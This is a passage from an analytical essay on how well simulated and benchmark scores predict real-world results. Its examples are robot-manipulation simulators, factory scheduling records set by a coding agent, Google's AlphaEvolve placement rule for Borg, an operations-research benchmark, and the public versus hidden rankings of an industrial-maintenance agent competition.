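In the paper's own table, the three agents trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the robot, against 0.55 for the six trained without it. These results are milder than the paper's statement that agents which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. Sliding had a larger effect on the simulated scores, which it inflated by about 0.20 for the agents trained with it and 0.13 for the others.

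### Counting the cost of a wrong ranking

Spearman's coefficient uses only ranks, so it doesn't measure how serious a simulator's ranking errors are. Ranking two controllers in the wrong order does little harm to a buyer who trusts the simulator if they really succeed 50% and 52% of the time, but it is a serious mistake if they succeed 20% and 60% of the time. When all the controllers perform about equally well, small random differences in the real results can drastically change Pearson's coefficient.

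Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore introduced the Mean Maximum Rank Violation, or MMRV. For each controller, it takes the largest real-world difference to any controller that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and then averages these differences over all controllers:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Here N is the number of controllers. V(i, j) is the difference between the real success rates of controllers i and j if the simulator orders them wrongly, and 0 if it orders them correctly. Lower values are better.

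Suppose three controllers have success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 in real attempts, and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 in simulation. The simulator ranks the second and third in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.1. The three controllers' largest violations are therefore 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the MMRV is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. If the simulator had swapped the first two instead, the largest violations would have been 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the MMRV would have been 0.2, but Spearman's coefficient is 0.5 in both cases.

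The same paper presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common set-ups in which a robot arm handles objects. The team replayed recorded arm movements in the simulator and tuned the simulated joints until the arm followed the real path. They then put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours and textures of the objects and the arm. Matching only some of these elements could make the results worse. In one test with drawers, matching the background and drawer but not the arm raised the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142, while matching all three lowered it to 0.050.

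For six controllers on one of the robots, SIMPLER had an average Pearson coefficient of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056 over three tasks. A common shortcut, measuring how closely a controller reproduces recorded movements, had a coefficient of only 0.308. SIMPLER also correctly predicted which of two controllers would be more sensitive to the look of the robot's arm. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to it and RT-1-X was less so. When the researchers covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's performance again fell more.

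### Strong and weak results in 2026

Some recent systems build the simulator from a video or photograph of the test scene. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a scene from a single video and compares five types of controller over seven tasks, with three to five controllers on each task. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 360-degree photograph and compares four kinds of controller at setting out tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth, in conditions ranging from familiar scenes to new rooms with new objects.

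Other comparisons came out worse. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports on five controllers tested in three existing simulators and on a real arm. In *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) present PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, software that estimates from video how far a robot got with its task. They applied it to nine controllers that had results in both the simulated and real halves of the RoboDojo benchmark.

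| Study | Controllers | Agreement between simulation and reality |
|---|---|---|
| Ranawaka and colleagues | 3 to 5 per task | Pearson 0.911, MMRV 0.018 |
| Lu and colleagues | 4, in 4 conditions | Pearson 0.91 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | Spearman 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70, by simulator |
| Liu, Shen and colleagues | 9 | Spearman 0.18 to 0.58, by measure |

### Why the results differ

Part of the gap comes from the range of controllers tested. In RoboDojo's real-world tests, the controller π0.5 succeeded in 17% of attempts, and the other eight each succeeded in less than 5%. The percentages are consistent with about 170 attempts for most controllers, which would mean about eight successes for second place and about three for joint sixth. No simulator could reliably predict a ranking based on so few successes.

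The choice of statistic matters a great deal with such results. For success rates, Spearman's coefficient is about 0.58. Pearson's is about 0.71, but drops to about 0.19 without π0.5. The MMRV is about 0.02, nearly as low as SimFoundry's, because eight controllers that all nearly always fail can't produce a large violation. A low MMRV is therefore meaningful only if the controllers' performance differs clearly. The lowest Spearman coefficient, 0.18, is for the furthest progress each controller made, which a model estimated from the videos. The two halves of RoboDojo also share only six tasks, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks.

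Studies that find strong correlations often include controllers that are easy to tell apart. Three of SIMPLER's six controllers were the same model at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026), which uses a learned video model as the simulator, also reports strong correlations, and some of its controllers were only partly trained. Telling an early version of a controller from a finished one helps a developer monitor training, but a buyer usually has to choose between finished controllers.

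WorldComposer's 0.91 similarly pools easy and hard conditions, and almost any simulator would show that new objects in a new room are harder. The results within each condition are more convincing. In all four, the controllers ranked in the same order by average score in simulation as in real rooms, apart from one tie. However, the controllers tested in simulation seem to have learned from 100 simulated demonstrations per task, and those tested in real rooms from 50 human demonstrations. If so, the study compared four training methods in two settings rather than testing the same trained controllers in both.

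The drop in performance also depended on the task. The RoboDojo controllers' progress fell most between simulation and the real robot when they hung mugs, inserted tubes or classified objects. It fell less when they stacked bowls or swept blocks, and on average they did slightly better in reality at filling a pen holder. Liu, Shen and colleagues attribute the larger drops to precise alignment and complex contact, which simulators reproduce less well. For example, a slightly wrong friction value can make a tube miss its hole, but may not matter for a block that can end up anywhere in a large area.

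WorldComposer shows how averages can hide such errors. Over all tasks and conditions, its controllers succeeded in 54% of simulated attempts and 52% of real ones. But the simulator was too easy for folding cloth (47% in simulation, 28% in reality) and too hard for opening the microwave (59% in simulation, 71% in reality), and the errors nearly cancelled in the average.

A simulator copied from the test scene may also predict results only for that scene. Kadian and colleagues also list the nine agents' simulated scores in other scanned buildings, many of them full of furniture. With sliding off, SPL scores from those buildings correlate at only about 0.24 with the robot's results in the laboratory, compared with 0.875 for the copy of the laboratory. With sliding on, the correlation for the other buildings is about 0.74, so the best setting for the copied room was not the best for the other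 buildings. The team never drove the robot in those buildings, so these figures don't show whether the simulator was accurate there. A company that wants to know how a robot will do in its customers' homes can't infer that from one well-copied room.

SIMPLER's results support the same conclusion. Its Pearson coefficient was 0.924 in its developers' study but averaged 0.402 in *A Practical Recipe*, which used other controllers and a different physical robot. The latter paper's comparison is noisy because it included only five real attempts for each controller, task and type of change. REALM, the best of the three simulators in that paper, also came closest to reproducing why controllers failed. Both in REALM and on the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most and changes in the scene's appearance hurt it least.

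Researchers can also adapt the controller to the simulator by training it briefly on simulated data before the test. In *A Practical Recipe*, this raised REALM's Spearman coefficient from 0.70 to 0.875, but too much training made controllers repeat fixed movements and hid how well they coped with change. PolaRiS, a 2025 system that also rebuilds real scenes, relies on this kind of training. Ranawaka and colleagues tested PolaRiS without it and got a Pearson coefficient more than 0.59 below SimFoundry's. Their result is useful to someone who wants to test an unmodified controller, but they are competitors and left out part of PolaRiS's usual procedure. A drawback of the extra training is that the controller tested in simulation is no longer quite the one on the robot.

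### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A laboratory doesn't have to choose between simulated and real trials. SureSim, the method that Badithela and colleagues propose, uses a small number of real trials to measure the simulator's bias and then corrects for it. The researchers test a controller on many objects in simulation and pick some of those objects at random for real trials. The estimate of real performance is:

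average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) on the paired objects

Suppose a controller averages 0.60 on 760 simulated objects. On the 60 objects that the researchers also test in reality, it averages 0.58 in simulation and 0.50 in reality. Adding the difference of −0.08 to 0.60 gives an estimate of 0.52. This is 0.02 higher than the real trials alone would have given, because the lower simulated score on those 60 objects suggests that they were slightly harder than the rest.

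More simulated runs make the first average more precise, but they do nothing for the correction, which depends only on the paired trials. The method therefore helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores themselves:

Var(real − simulated) < Var(real)

The left side equals Var(real) + Var(simulated) − 2 × Cov(real, simulated), where the covariance measures how much the two scores vary together. If the real and simulated scores have the same variance, the condition holds only when their correlation is above 0.5. This correlation is calculated across objects for a single controller, whereas the SRCC is calculated across controllers, so a simulator can rank controllers well and still be bad at predicting which objects one of them will drop.

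The team tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired real and simulated trials at a time. One controller had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on the other objects. The correlation between its real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the average width of the 90% interval for its real score from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for the same precision. For π0, a more general controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in real trials was over 20%.

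The researchers then left out one of π0's four starting positions, which was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality. The correlation fell from 0.59 to −0.05, and the simulated runs no longer helped at all. The simulator had correctly predicted little beyond the difficulty of that position. Among the easier positions, its results didn't predict which attempts would fail, just as RoboDojo's simulator could not reliably rank controllers with similar success rates.

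SureSim's intervals remain valid even with a poor simulator, although they may be wider than those from real trials alone. This assumes that the extra simulated objects are of the same kind as the real ones, which the team could only approximate with similar objects from an existing library of 3D models. A laboratory can't know in advance how closely simulated and real scores will correlate, so it has to run some paired trials first. If the differences between the paired scores vary as much as the real scores do, it should spend the rest of its budget on real trials.

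## Scheduling: an exact score for a plan, and what happens when the plan is used

A program that scores a factory schedule only has to add up hours, so it avoids the errors a robot simulator can make in modeling how a tube slides or how a room looks. Its score is exact if every job takes the listed time and every delivery arrives when it should. It is harder to find out whether the plan would still do well if job or delivery times differed from those in the schedule.

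### Makespan, best-known value and lower bound

In a shop-scheduling problem, a set of jobs must pass through a set of machines. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, each operation needs a particular machine for a known time, and a machine can handle only one operation at a time. A schedule gives every operation a start time. The usual score is the makespan, the time when the last job finishes, so lower is better.

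Suppose a workshop has three jobs, and each goes first to machine 1 and then to machine 2. Job A needs 3 hours on machine 1 and 2 hours on machine 2, job B needs 1 and 4, and job C needs 2 and 1.

In the order A-B-C, machine 1 finishes A at hour 3, B at hour 4 and C at hour 6. Machine 2 works on A from hour 3 to 5, on B from 5 to 9 and on C from 9 to 10, so the makespan is 10. In the order B-A-C, machine 1 finishes B at hour 1, so machine 2 can start then. It works without a pause, on B until hour 5, on A until hour 7 and on C until hour 8, so the makespan is 8.

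No schedule can finish in less than 8 hours. Machine 2 has 7 hours of work, and it can't start before hour 1 because every job first spends at least an hour on machine 1. A makespan that no schedule can beat is called a lower bound. The best-known value is the shortest makespan anyone has found. When it equals a lower bound, the schedule that achieved it is optimal and researchers call the problem closed. Large problems can stay open for years, with a gap between the two numbers.

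### A late delivery

Now suppose B's material doesn't arrive until hour 5, and the workshop keeps to its planned order. Under B-A-C, machine 1 stands idle for five hours and the last job finishes at hour 13. Under A-B-C, the workshop processes A while it waits and finishes at hour 11, so B-A-C is now the worse plan despite its better score. The same reversal happens across all six possible orders.

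| Order | Makespan as planned | Makespan if B's material arrives at hour 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 10 | 11 |
| A-C-B | 10 | 10 |
| B-A-C | 8 | 13 |
| B-C-A | 8 | 13 |
| C-A-B | 11 | 11 |
| C-B-A | 9 | 12 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is about −0.86. Every score in the first column is correct, but the two plans that rank best there rank worst in the second.

If the material is late with probability *p*, B-A-C takes 8 + 5*p* hours on average, whereas A-C-B takes 10 hours either way. B-A-C is therefore still better on average if the delivery is late less than 40% of the time. A workshop that has promised the goods by hour 10 might prefer A-C-B. *The robust single machine scheduling problem with uncertain release and processing times* (2014) draws the same distinction between planning for the best average and planning for the best worst case. If the manager hears about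 the delay at hour 0 and switches from B-A-C to A-C-B, the delay adds two hours instead of five.

Other things can go wrong besides late material. *Toward Robust Manufacturing Scheduling* (2022) points out that a damaged product may have to repeat several operations, which a planner can't represent just by allowing more time for one of them. It also warns that a plan made without accounting for uncertainty may be impossible to carry out.

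A planner can make a plan's score a better predictor of how the plan will perform in use by changing the numbers that go into the score. *Proactive Algorithms for Job Shop Scheduling with Probabilistic Durations* (2011) compares methods for scheduling job shops in which the length of each operation is random. Some of these methods search as if the lengths were fixed. The correlation between the makespan with fixed lengths and the makespan with random ones was a key factor in how well they did. Choosing fixed lengths that accounted for the variance in each operation's length produced strong correlations and good schedules.

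### New records on open problems

*Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a coding agent could replace a commercial solver, a general-purpose program that companies license to find good schedules. The agent was Claude Code, which runs Anthropic's models, and it could use only open-source tools and code it wrote itself.

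The largest problem in the study has 100 jobs that each visit 1,000 machines, for a total of 100,000 operations. The longest job takes 522,298 time units even if it never waits, so that is the lower bound. The commercial solver OptalCP had found the best-known value, 533,080, in three hours with 16 parallel workers.

The models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 worked on this problem without human help in sixteen sessions, each with up to five hours and usually four processor cores. Fifteen sessions produced a valid schedule. Claude Opus 5 beat the best-known value in five of its six sessions, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not beat it in any of its ten. The best session reached a value of 527,000 in 102 minutes and cost about $10.

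The first approach in that session was to shorten a schedule directly, which got stuck at a finishing time near 593,000. The next was to fix a finishing time and look for a schedule that met it. Each operation could then start only slightly later than it would if its job never waited. With a finishing time of 527,000, for example, the longest job can wait at most 4,702 units in total, less than 1% of its length. Any schedule within these limits finishes on time, so the program only had to keep each job's operations in order and remove clashes between jobs that needed the same machine at once. Clashes were fairly easy to remove because the machines are idle about 90% of the time. Whenever the program succeeded, it lowered the finishing time and tried again.

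The researchers then ran the program unchanged on all ten problems of this size in the collection. It beat the best-known value on every one and reached the lower bound on two. They also ran two commercial solvers on the same workstation with the same time and number of cores. A second comparison used a different program by the agent on 60 flexible job shops, in which an operation can go to any of several machines.

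| Solver | Ten large job shops, 30 minutes: mean excess over the lower bound | 60 flexible job shops, 2 minutes: mean excess over the best-known value |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent | 0.53% | 0.60% |
| CP Optimizer | 3.79% | 1.42% |
| Hexaly | 3.30% | 2.85% |

On the large job shops, even the worst run of the agent's program beat the best run of either commercial solver on all ten problems. But the time limits don't include the time the agent needed to write its programs. The commercial solvers also ran with standard models and default settings, so an expert might have gotten better results from them. And they are built to handle any scheduling problem, whereas the agent could tailor its program to one kind.

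The tailoring affected the agent's results when the type of problem changed. In a third group of problems, two robot vehicles carry the jobs between machines. The agent's program for this group improved the record on seven of ten problems where the vehicles were the bottleneck. On 21 others, where the machines were the bottleneck, a published method based on CP Optimizer beat the program on 20 and tied with it on one.

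Contamination is less of a worry here than in most benchmarks. The problems are public and may well be in the models' training data, but a model can't have memorised a schedule that nobody had found. A checker that shares no code with the agent's programs verified every schedule. Such checks matter even for a score as simple as a makespan. For the ten vehicle problems, Albrecht and colleagues found that four values in earlier papers were lower than any schedule for the public problem files could achieve. Two other published schedules sent an operation to a machine that couldn't perform it.

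### What the researchers contributed

In the study's autonomous runs, the agent received a task description with a target and chose its own method. In the assisted runs, the researchers set goals, gave feedback, supplied papers and managed computing time, but wrote no solver code.

Before two final improvement campaigns, the agents' work had produced new best-known values for 28 problems. Eleven of these originated in autonomous sessions: the ten large job shops, on which the researchers re-ran the program from the best session, and one flexible job shop. The other seventeen came from programs that the agent wrote in assisted sessions. In the final campaigns, which lasted 24 and 13.5 hours, the researchers chose the goal and the agent planned its own experiments. These campaigns raised the total to 35 records and ten closed problems. By 9 November, another contributor had reported results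 that equalled or beat eight of the record values, all for flexible job shops.

One good run can set a record even if most runs do worse. On the flexible job shop problem where an autonomous session improved on the best-known value of 412, twelve autonomous sessions ended between 404 and 479 (lower is better). Only two beat 412, so a factory that runs one session each morning would usually get a schedule worse than the old record.

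The study didn't test the schedules against breakdowns or late deliveries. The new schedule for the largest problem is 1.4% shorter than the old one, and an interruption could easily add more time than that. Albrecht and colleagues caution that industrial problems are often less regular than benchmarks and have additional constraints, so the agent's advantage may not carry over.

### Choosing jobs one at a time

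Some scheduling tests include disturbances. *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) simulates flexible job shops in which jobs arrive during the run, machines break down and due dates change. A language model picks the next operation each time a decision is due, instead of writing a program or a complete plan.

The researchers compared ten models with 24 dispatching rules, each of which combines a simple formula for ordering jobs, such as "take the shortest job first", with a way of choosing the machine. They scored each schedule by how far its makespan, the time needed to finish all the jobs, exceeded that of the best schedule they had observed for the same problem. Across 70 problems, the models averaged between 1.01% and 1.93% above the best schedule. The best single rule, which starts with the newest job, averaged 1.11%, and its difference from the best model could easily be due to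 chance. The worst rule averaged 52%.

This result can't be compared directly with the job-shop records, although it looks poor beside them. The models in DynaSchedBench were mostly small or older, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 Mini. The test also leaves little room to stand out, since even the median rule came within 2% of the best schedule found in the study. A better scheduler might show that all the tested ones were further from the optimum than they seemed.

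Cao and colleagues also report what they call an "Observability Paradox". A model's schedules averaged 0.65% above the best schedule when it received summary statistics, but 1.66% above when it received fuller information about the structure of the problem. The standard error of the 1.66% average is about one percentage point, and the medians are close, at 0.25% and 0.35%, so a few bad schedules could account for most of the difference.

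Asking a model to choose every job can also be too slow, because a model may take several seconds to respond and a fast production line needs a decision within milliseconds. *Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) proposes letting a simple rule run the shop while a language model writes possible replacements in the background. A new rule replaces the current one only after it performs better in simulation by a set margin. As in the record-setting study, the model writes a scheduling program, but this program reacts to events instead of fixing the whole plan in advance.

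### Google's rule for placing computing jobs

Google has used a reactive rule of this kind in its data centres. Its scheduler, Borg, assigns each incoming computing job to a machine. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are free, so those processors are wasted, or "stranded".

AlphaEvolve, an agent built by Google DeepMind, searched for a better way to choose the machine. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each new version through an automatic grader, and bases further proposals on the successful versions. For Borg, the grader was a simulator of Google's data centres, using records of past jobs and machine capacity.

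The resulting rule is short enough to work through by hand. For each machine, let *c* be the job's processor needs divided by the machine's free processors, and *m* the same fraction for memory. The rule gives the machine this score:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so *m* is 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. The first machine ranks higher, and the job would take half of its free processors and half of its free memory. On the second machine, the job would also take half of the free processors but would leave 56 gigabytes of memory, much of which might be stranded.

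Google's engineers tested the rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, and it beat the existing rule there too. The new rule could do little damage because it only ranks machines that Borg has already determined can run the job. A bad score could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it. The engineers could also read and debug the formula, which was one reason they chose it over a neural network trained by trial and error.

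Google then introduced the rule across all its data centres. *AlphaEvolve*, the system's white paper, reports that measurements after the release confirmed the simulator's results and that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the rule had by then been in use for over a year. This is good evidence for a claim about change, because an agent worked directly to raise a simulated score and the real result improved too. However, the evidence comes from the company itself, and the white paper's account of Borg doesn't give the simulated gain, so outsiders can't calculate the level gap.

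### Why the score carried over

*LAVA* (2024), a paper on another change to Borg, gives both simulated and real figures. It concerns virtual machines, which are rented computers that share a physical one. Google's researchers, not an agent, designed a rule that groups virtual machines predicted to end at similar times, so that more physical machines become completely empty. Empty machines are useful for maintenance and for very large jobs. Worah and Maas (2025), in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, equate a one-percentage-point increase in empty machines with about 1% of a cluster's capacity.

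In simulations of 24 groups of machines over seven weeks, the rule raised the share of empty machines by 6.1 percentage points on average. Pilots in five real groups measured gains of 2.3, 2.7, 4.9, 6.1 and 9.2 points. A full release for one type of virtual machine raised the share by 4 points. The rule helped in real use, as the simulations predicted, but the gain from the full release was about two-thirds of the simulated average. The groups and months differed, so simulator error may explain only part of that gap.

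The paper also presents a more ambitious rule, which puts short-lived virtual machines next to long-lived ones. It did 0.4 points better than the first rule in simulation, but as of October 2025 Google had reported only simulated results for it. The first rule's simulated and real gains differ by about two points, so a 0.4-point lead is rather weak evidence that the second rule would do better in use.

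Several features of data centres probably help these scores predict real performance. The simulator doesn't have to model physics, and in the virtual-machine study it ran the same scheduling code as the real system. The workloads are records of real jobs, including their irregular sizes and arrival times, whereas the workshop's plan assumed a delivery would come on time, and it didn't. The score also comes close to measuring what Google wants, which is capacity that jobs can use.

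Borg also uses the rule to make a new decision for each job as it arrives. If a job comes five hours late, Borg places other jobs in the meantime, much as the workshop manager did by switching to A-C-B. And Borg places so many jobs that one unlucky decision hardly affects the average, unlike in a workshop with three jobs.

Google still had to measure the result after release, for the same reason that roboticists pair simulated trials with real ones. This is difficult because workloads change all the time, so a gain may have nothing to do with the new rule. In three of the pilots, the researchers therefore used the new rule on only half of a group of machines.

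### Finding out what the problem is

Borg's engineers could state their goal as a formula, but companies that hire a scheduling expert often can't. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from paid projects in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like routes, stock and production. The benchmark has 31 tasks from ten industrial settings, and the original projects were worth $3.68 million in total.

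The agent receives a short brief and the client's data files with identifying details removed. The brief leaves out facts the agent needs, and the agent can ask a simulated client for them at any time. A language model picks the relevant facts from a fixed list, a program checks which ones the client may disclose, and another language model words the reply. Each reply reveals at most three new facts. The client answers questions about the business but refuses to advise on the mathematics.

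Hidden programs then check whether the agent's plan is feasible, meaning it breaks none of the client's rules. A task may include several test cases, and the plan has to pass all of them. If it does, the grader compares it with the solution a human expert delivered and the client accepted. When a lower result is better, the quality is the expert's result divided by the agent's. If the expert's plan costs $100,000 and the agent's costs $95,000, the quality is about 1.05. An infeasible plan gets 0, however cheap it is. The main score is the average quality over all tasks, so the expert scores 100% by definition.

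Wang and colleagues tested eleven models five times on each task, using Claude Code as the scaffold. They also tested three of the models with the Codex scaffold.

| Model and scaffold | Feasible plans | Quality of feasible plans | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 92.9% | 100.7% | 93.6% |
| Grok 4.6, Claude Code | 88.4% | 97.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code | 84.5% | 100.6% | 85.0% |
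| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.4% | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| Hy3, Claude Code | 45.2% | 96.9% | 43.8% |

When an agent's plan was feasible, it was about as good as the expert's, whichever model produced it. The models differed mainly in how often they produced a feasible plan. Claude Opus 5, the model behind the autonomous job-shop record, broke at least one of the client's rules in more than a fifth of its attempts. The scaffold mattered here too. Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by nearly nine points but cut GLM-5.3-Flash's from 63% to 34%.

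The researchers also classified the agents' errors. For nine of the eleven models, the most common errors were in stating the problem, such as leaving out a constraint or choosing the wrong objective. For the other two, they were in writing and delivering the program.

One task shows how small such a mistake can be. A bicycle-hire company wants to know which bikes to move between stations over the next four hours. Future demand is unknown, so the plan should minimise the cost of moving bikes plus the average loss over four past periods. Suppose one move costs $20 and reduces the loss by $10 in each period. The company shouldn't make the move, because it would pay $20 to save an average of $10. But a program that adds the moving cost to the sum of the four losses and then divides the total by four calculates (20 − 40)/4, or −5, and recommends the move. It may find the exact optimum of this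 formula, but the formula counts only a quarter of the moving cost. Checking the movements and stock levels wouldn't reveal this error, so the benchmark also uses a language model to review the program's code.

The agents asked between 87% and 98% of their questions before writing any code to solve the task. Questions at some later stages led to a confirmed fix more often, up to 71% of the time for one model, compared with 11% to 37% for the early ones. This may be because agents that ask late have already run into a specific problem. Routine early questions about the rules counted as leading to no fix, even if the answers prevented mistakes.

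OR-License is closer to real work than the job-shop records, since its tasks, data and reference solutions come from real projects. But no client used the agents' plans, and the simulated client can only answer from its list. The agents were also at some disadvantage compared with the expert, because they could not revise a plan after delivering it. The expert's score is based on the version the client finally accepted, so an expert who overlooked a rule in a draft could have corrected it after the client complained.

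## A competition for industrial maintenance agents: public and hidden rankings

Competitions often score entries on two sets of tasks. Competitors see their ranking on a public set while they improve their entries, and a hidden set helps decide the final result. Comparing the two scores shows how well success on the public tasks predicts success on tasks that competitors couldn't tune for. A 2025 competition at the data science conference CODS allows this comparison for agents that help maintain industrial equipment.

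### Questions about chillers

The competition used AssetOpsBench, an IBM benchmark of 141 tasks, mostly about the chillers and air handling units that cool data centres. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe four specialist agents in *AssetOpsBench*. One fetches sensor readings, one links possible failures to the sensors that could detect them, one makes forecasts, and one searches maintenance records.

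One task is to forecast Chiller 9's energy use for the week of 27 April 2020. The chiller had drawn no power for days, so the right response is that the data don't support a forecast. A simple program can't reliably check such an answer, so a language model compares the agent's work with a description of a good response. To choose that model, the developers compared several candidates' judgments with those of four human experts on 40 tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts only 69% of the time, so the developers chose Llama 4 Maverick, which agreed more often.

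All entries had to use the same language model, Llama-3-70B, so teams competed only on the software around it. On the planning track, they rewrote the model's instructions for breaking a request into steps for the specialists. On the execution track, they changed how the steps run, for example what happens when a specialist returns an error. CODS allowed each team 50 submissions. The platform ran each team's code on tasks it didn't reveal and returned scores and a diagnosis of the failures.

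*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered and 24 of them achieved a public score above zero. The organisers then ran the best entries on the hidden tasks, 20 for planning and 13 for execution. Only the eleven teams with results on both tracks received a final rank.

### How the public score decided the winner

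The public and hidden scores are the percentages of eleven tasks that an entry completed. The organisers combined them as follows:

track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × semantic match

final score = 0.4 × planning score + 0.6 × execution score

The semantic match measures similarity in meaning. The organisers left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other two scores ran from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points to a track score. If they had put it on the same scale, the top two teams would have swapped places.

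The weights given to the two scores mattered even more. Teams had up to 50 attempts to raise their public score, which counted twice as much as their hidden one.

| Team and final rank | Planning: public, hidden | Execution: public, hidden | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Maintenance Crew, 1st | 71.4, 45.5 | 72.7, 45.5 | 57.0 |
| WaterLevel, 2nd | 72.7, 54.5 | 63.6, 54.5 | 56.8 |
| BlueCube, 4th | 72.7, 54.5 | 45.5, 63.6 | 51.9 |

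The winner, Smart Maintenance Crew, scored lower than the other two teams on the hidden tasks in both tracks. With hidden scores alone and the same track weights, the totals would have been 45.5 for Smart Maintenance Crew, 54.5 for WaterLevel and 60.0 for BlueCube.

### What eleven teams can show

In an appendix, Patel and colleagues report a Spearman coefficient between public and hidden scores of 0.62 for planning (p = 0.04) and −0.13 for execution (p = 0.71). The p-value is the probability of a coefficient at least this far from zero if the two sets of scores were unrelated. It depends on the number of teams, *n*, so a reader can work backwards from it with the usual approximation:

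t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

The planning correlation of *r* = 0.62 gives *t* ≈ 2.37 and a p-value of 0.04 with 11 teams. With all 20 planning entries, the p-value would have been below 0.01. The execution correlation of −0.13 also fits 11 teams, whereas 13 entries would have given a p-value of about 0.67. Both correlations therefore probably cover only the 11 teams in the final ranking, although the main text reports the −0.13 for 13 entries. The main text also gives a correlation of 0.69 for all 20 planning entries.

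With eleven teams, a rough 95% interval for the correlation between public and hidden scores runs from 0.03 to 0.89 for planning and from −0.68 to 0.51 for execution. Public planning scores probably had some predictive value, but it could have been anywhere from slight to excellent. The execution result is compatible with no relationship, a moderate positive one or a strong negative one, so the paper's statement that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance" is too strong.

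The hidden test was also bad at telling entries apart. All 35 runs failed on four of the eleven hidden tasks. Three of these concerned maintenance records. The fourth was a question about which types of time-series analysis the system supports, and every run scored zero on every measure, even clarity, which may point to a fault in the test. The ranking therefore depended on the other seven tasks, which had completion rates between 66% and 86%. If every entry had the same 74% chance of completing each of the seven, luck alone would typically move a score by about 11 points. The near-zero correlation may simply mean that the execution entries were about equally good, much as in the robot tests where nearly all controllers failed.

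The public tasks had a similar problem. Entries almost never completed three of them, so the best public planning score was 8 out of 11 (72.7%), shared by four teams. Ndzomga recommends ranking agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed, because tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails reveal little about how agents rank. Selecting tasks this way preserved rankings well with 44% to 70% fewer tasks. By the competition's completion rates, only three public tasks and two hidden ones fall in that range.

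The hidden tasks were also less new than the organisers had promised. CODS had announced tasks from different datasets and other kinds of equipment, but the published list includes hidden tasks that closely resemble public ones. One public task was about which Chiller 6 failures can be detected from its supply temperature, and the hidden version was about which can be detected from temperature and power sensors. Another pair differs mainly in covering the first week of June 2020 instead of the whole month. Even a perfect correlation between public and hidden results would mostly have shown that the entries keep their order when tasks are reworded or slightly changed, not that the order would be the same for pumps or trains. Results can change a lot between kinds of equipment. In the benchmark developers' tests, agents completed only 27% of tasks about a metro train's compressor but almost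 all of those from a system already in production.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose 20 agents each have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts 50 tasks. The standard deviation of their scores is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The highest of 20 values from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader will score about 63%. On 50 new tasks, the same agent's expected score is 50%. Even without cheating or overfitting, the leader's score is inflated because it was selected as the highest. With 11 tasks instead of 50, the leader would average about 77%.

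The same thing happens when one team submits 20 equally good versions and keeps the best. CODS used each team's best public submission for the hidden test. The planning entries averaged 54.0 on the public tasks and 42.7 on the hidden ones, and selection probably explains part of that drop. Teams generally made fewer execution submissions, and the average for those entries fell only from 54.5 to 53.2. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of tasks may also have contributed.

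For the entries selected to run on the hidden tasks, the average completion rate fell from about 54% on public tasks to 47% on hidden ones. Patel and colleagues conclude that the entries had not overfitted, but they compare the 47% with a public average of 43% that includes early and failed versions.

A hidden test corrects this bias if the organisers choose the entries beforehand and run them once. If they then pick the winner by hidden score, that score will be inflated too.

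### Little overfitting on Kaggle

Besides selecting lucky entries, repeated submission can lead competitors to gradually fit their entries to the particular test cases, because they learn from each new public score which changes suit those cases. *The Ladder* (2015) explains that a public score may then no longer be an unbiased estimate of true performance, and proposes a leaderboard designed to resist this. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) shows that competitors could still badly overfit that leaderboard when the test sample was small.

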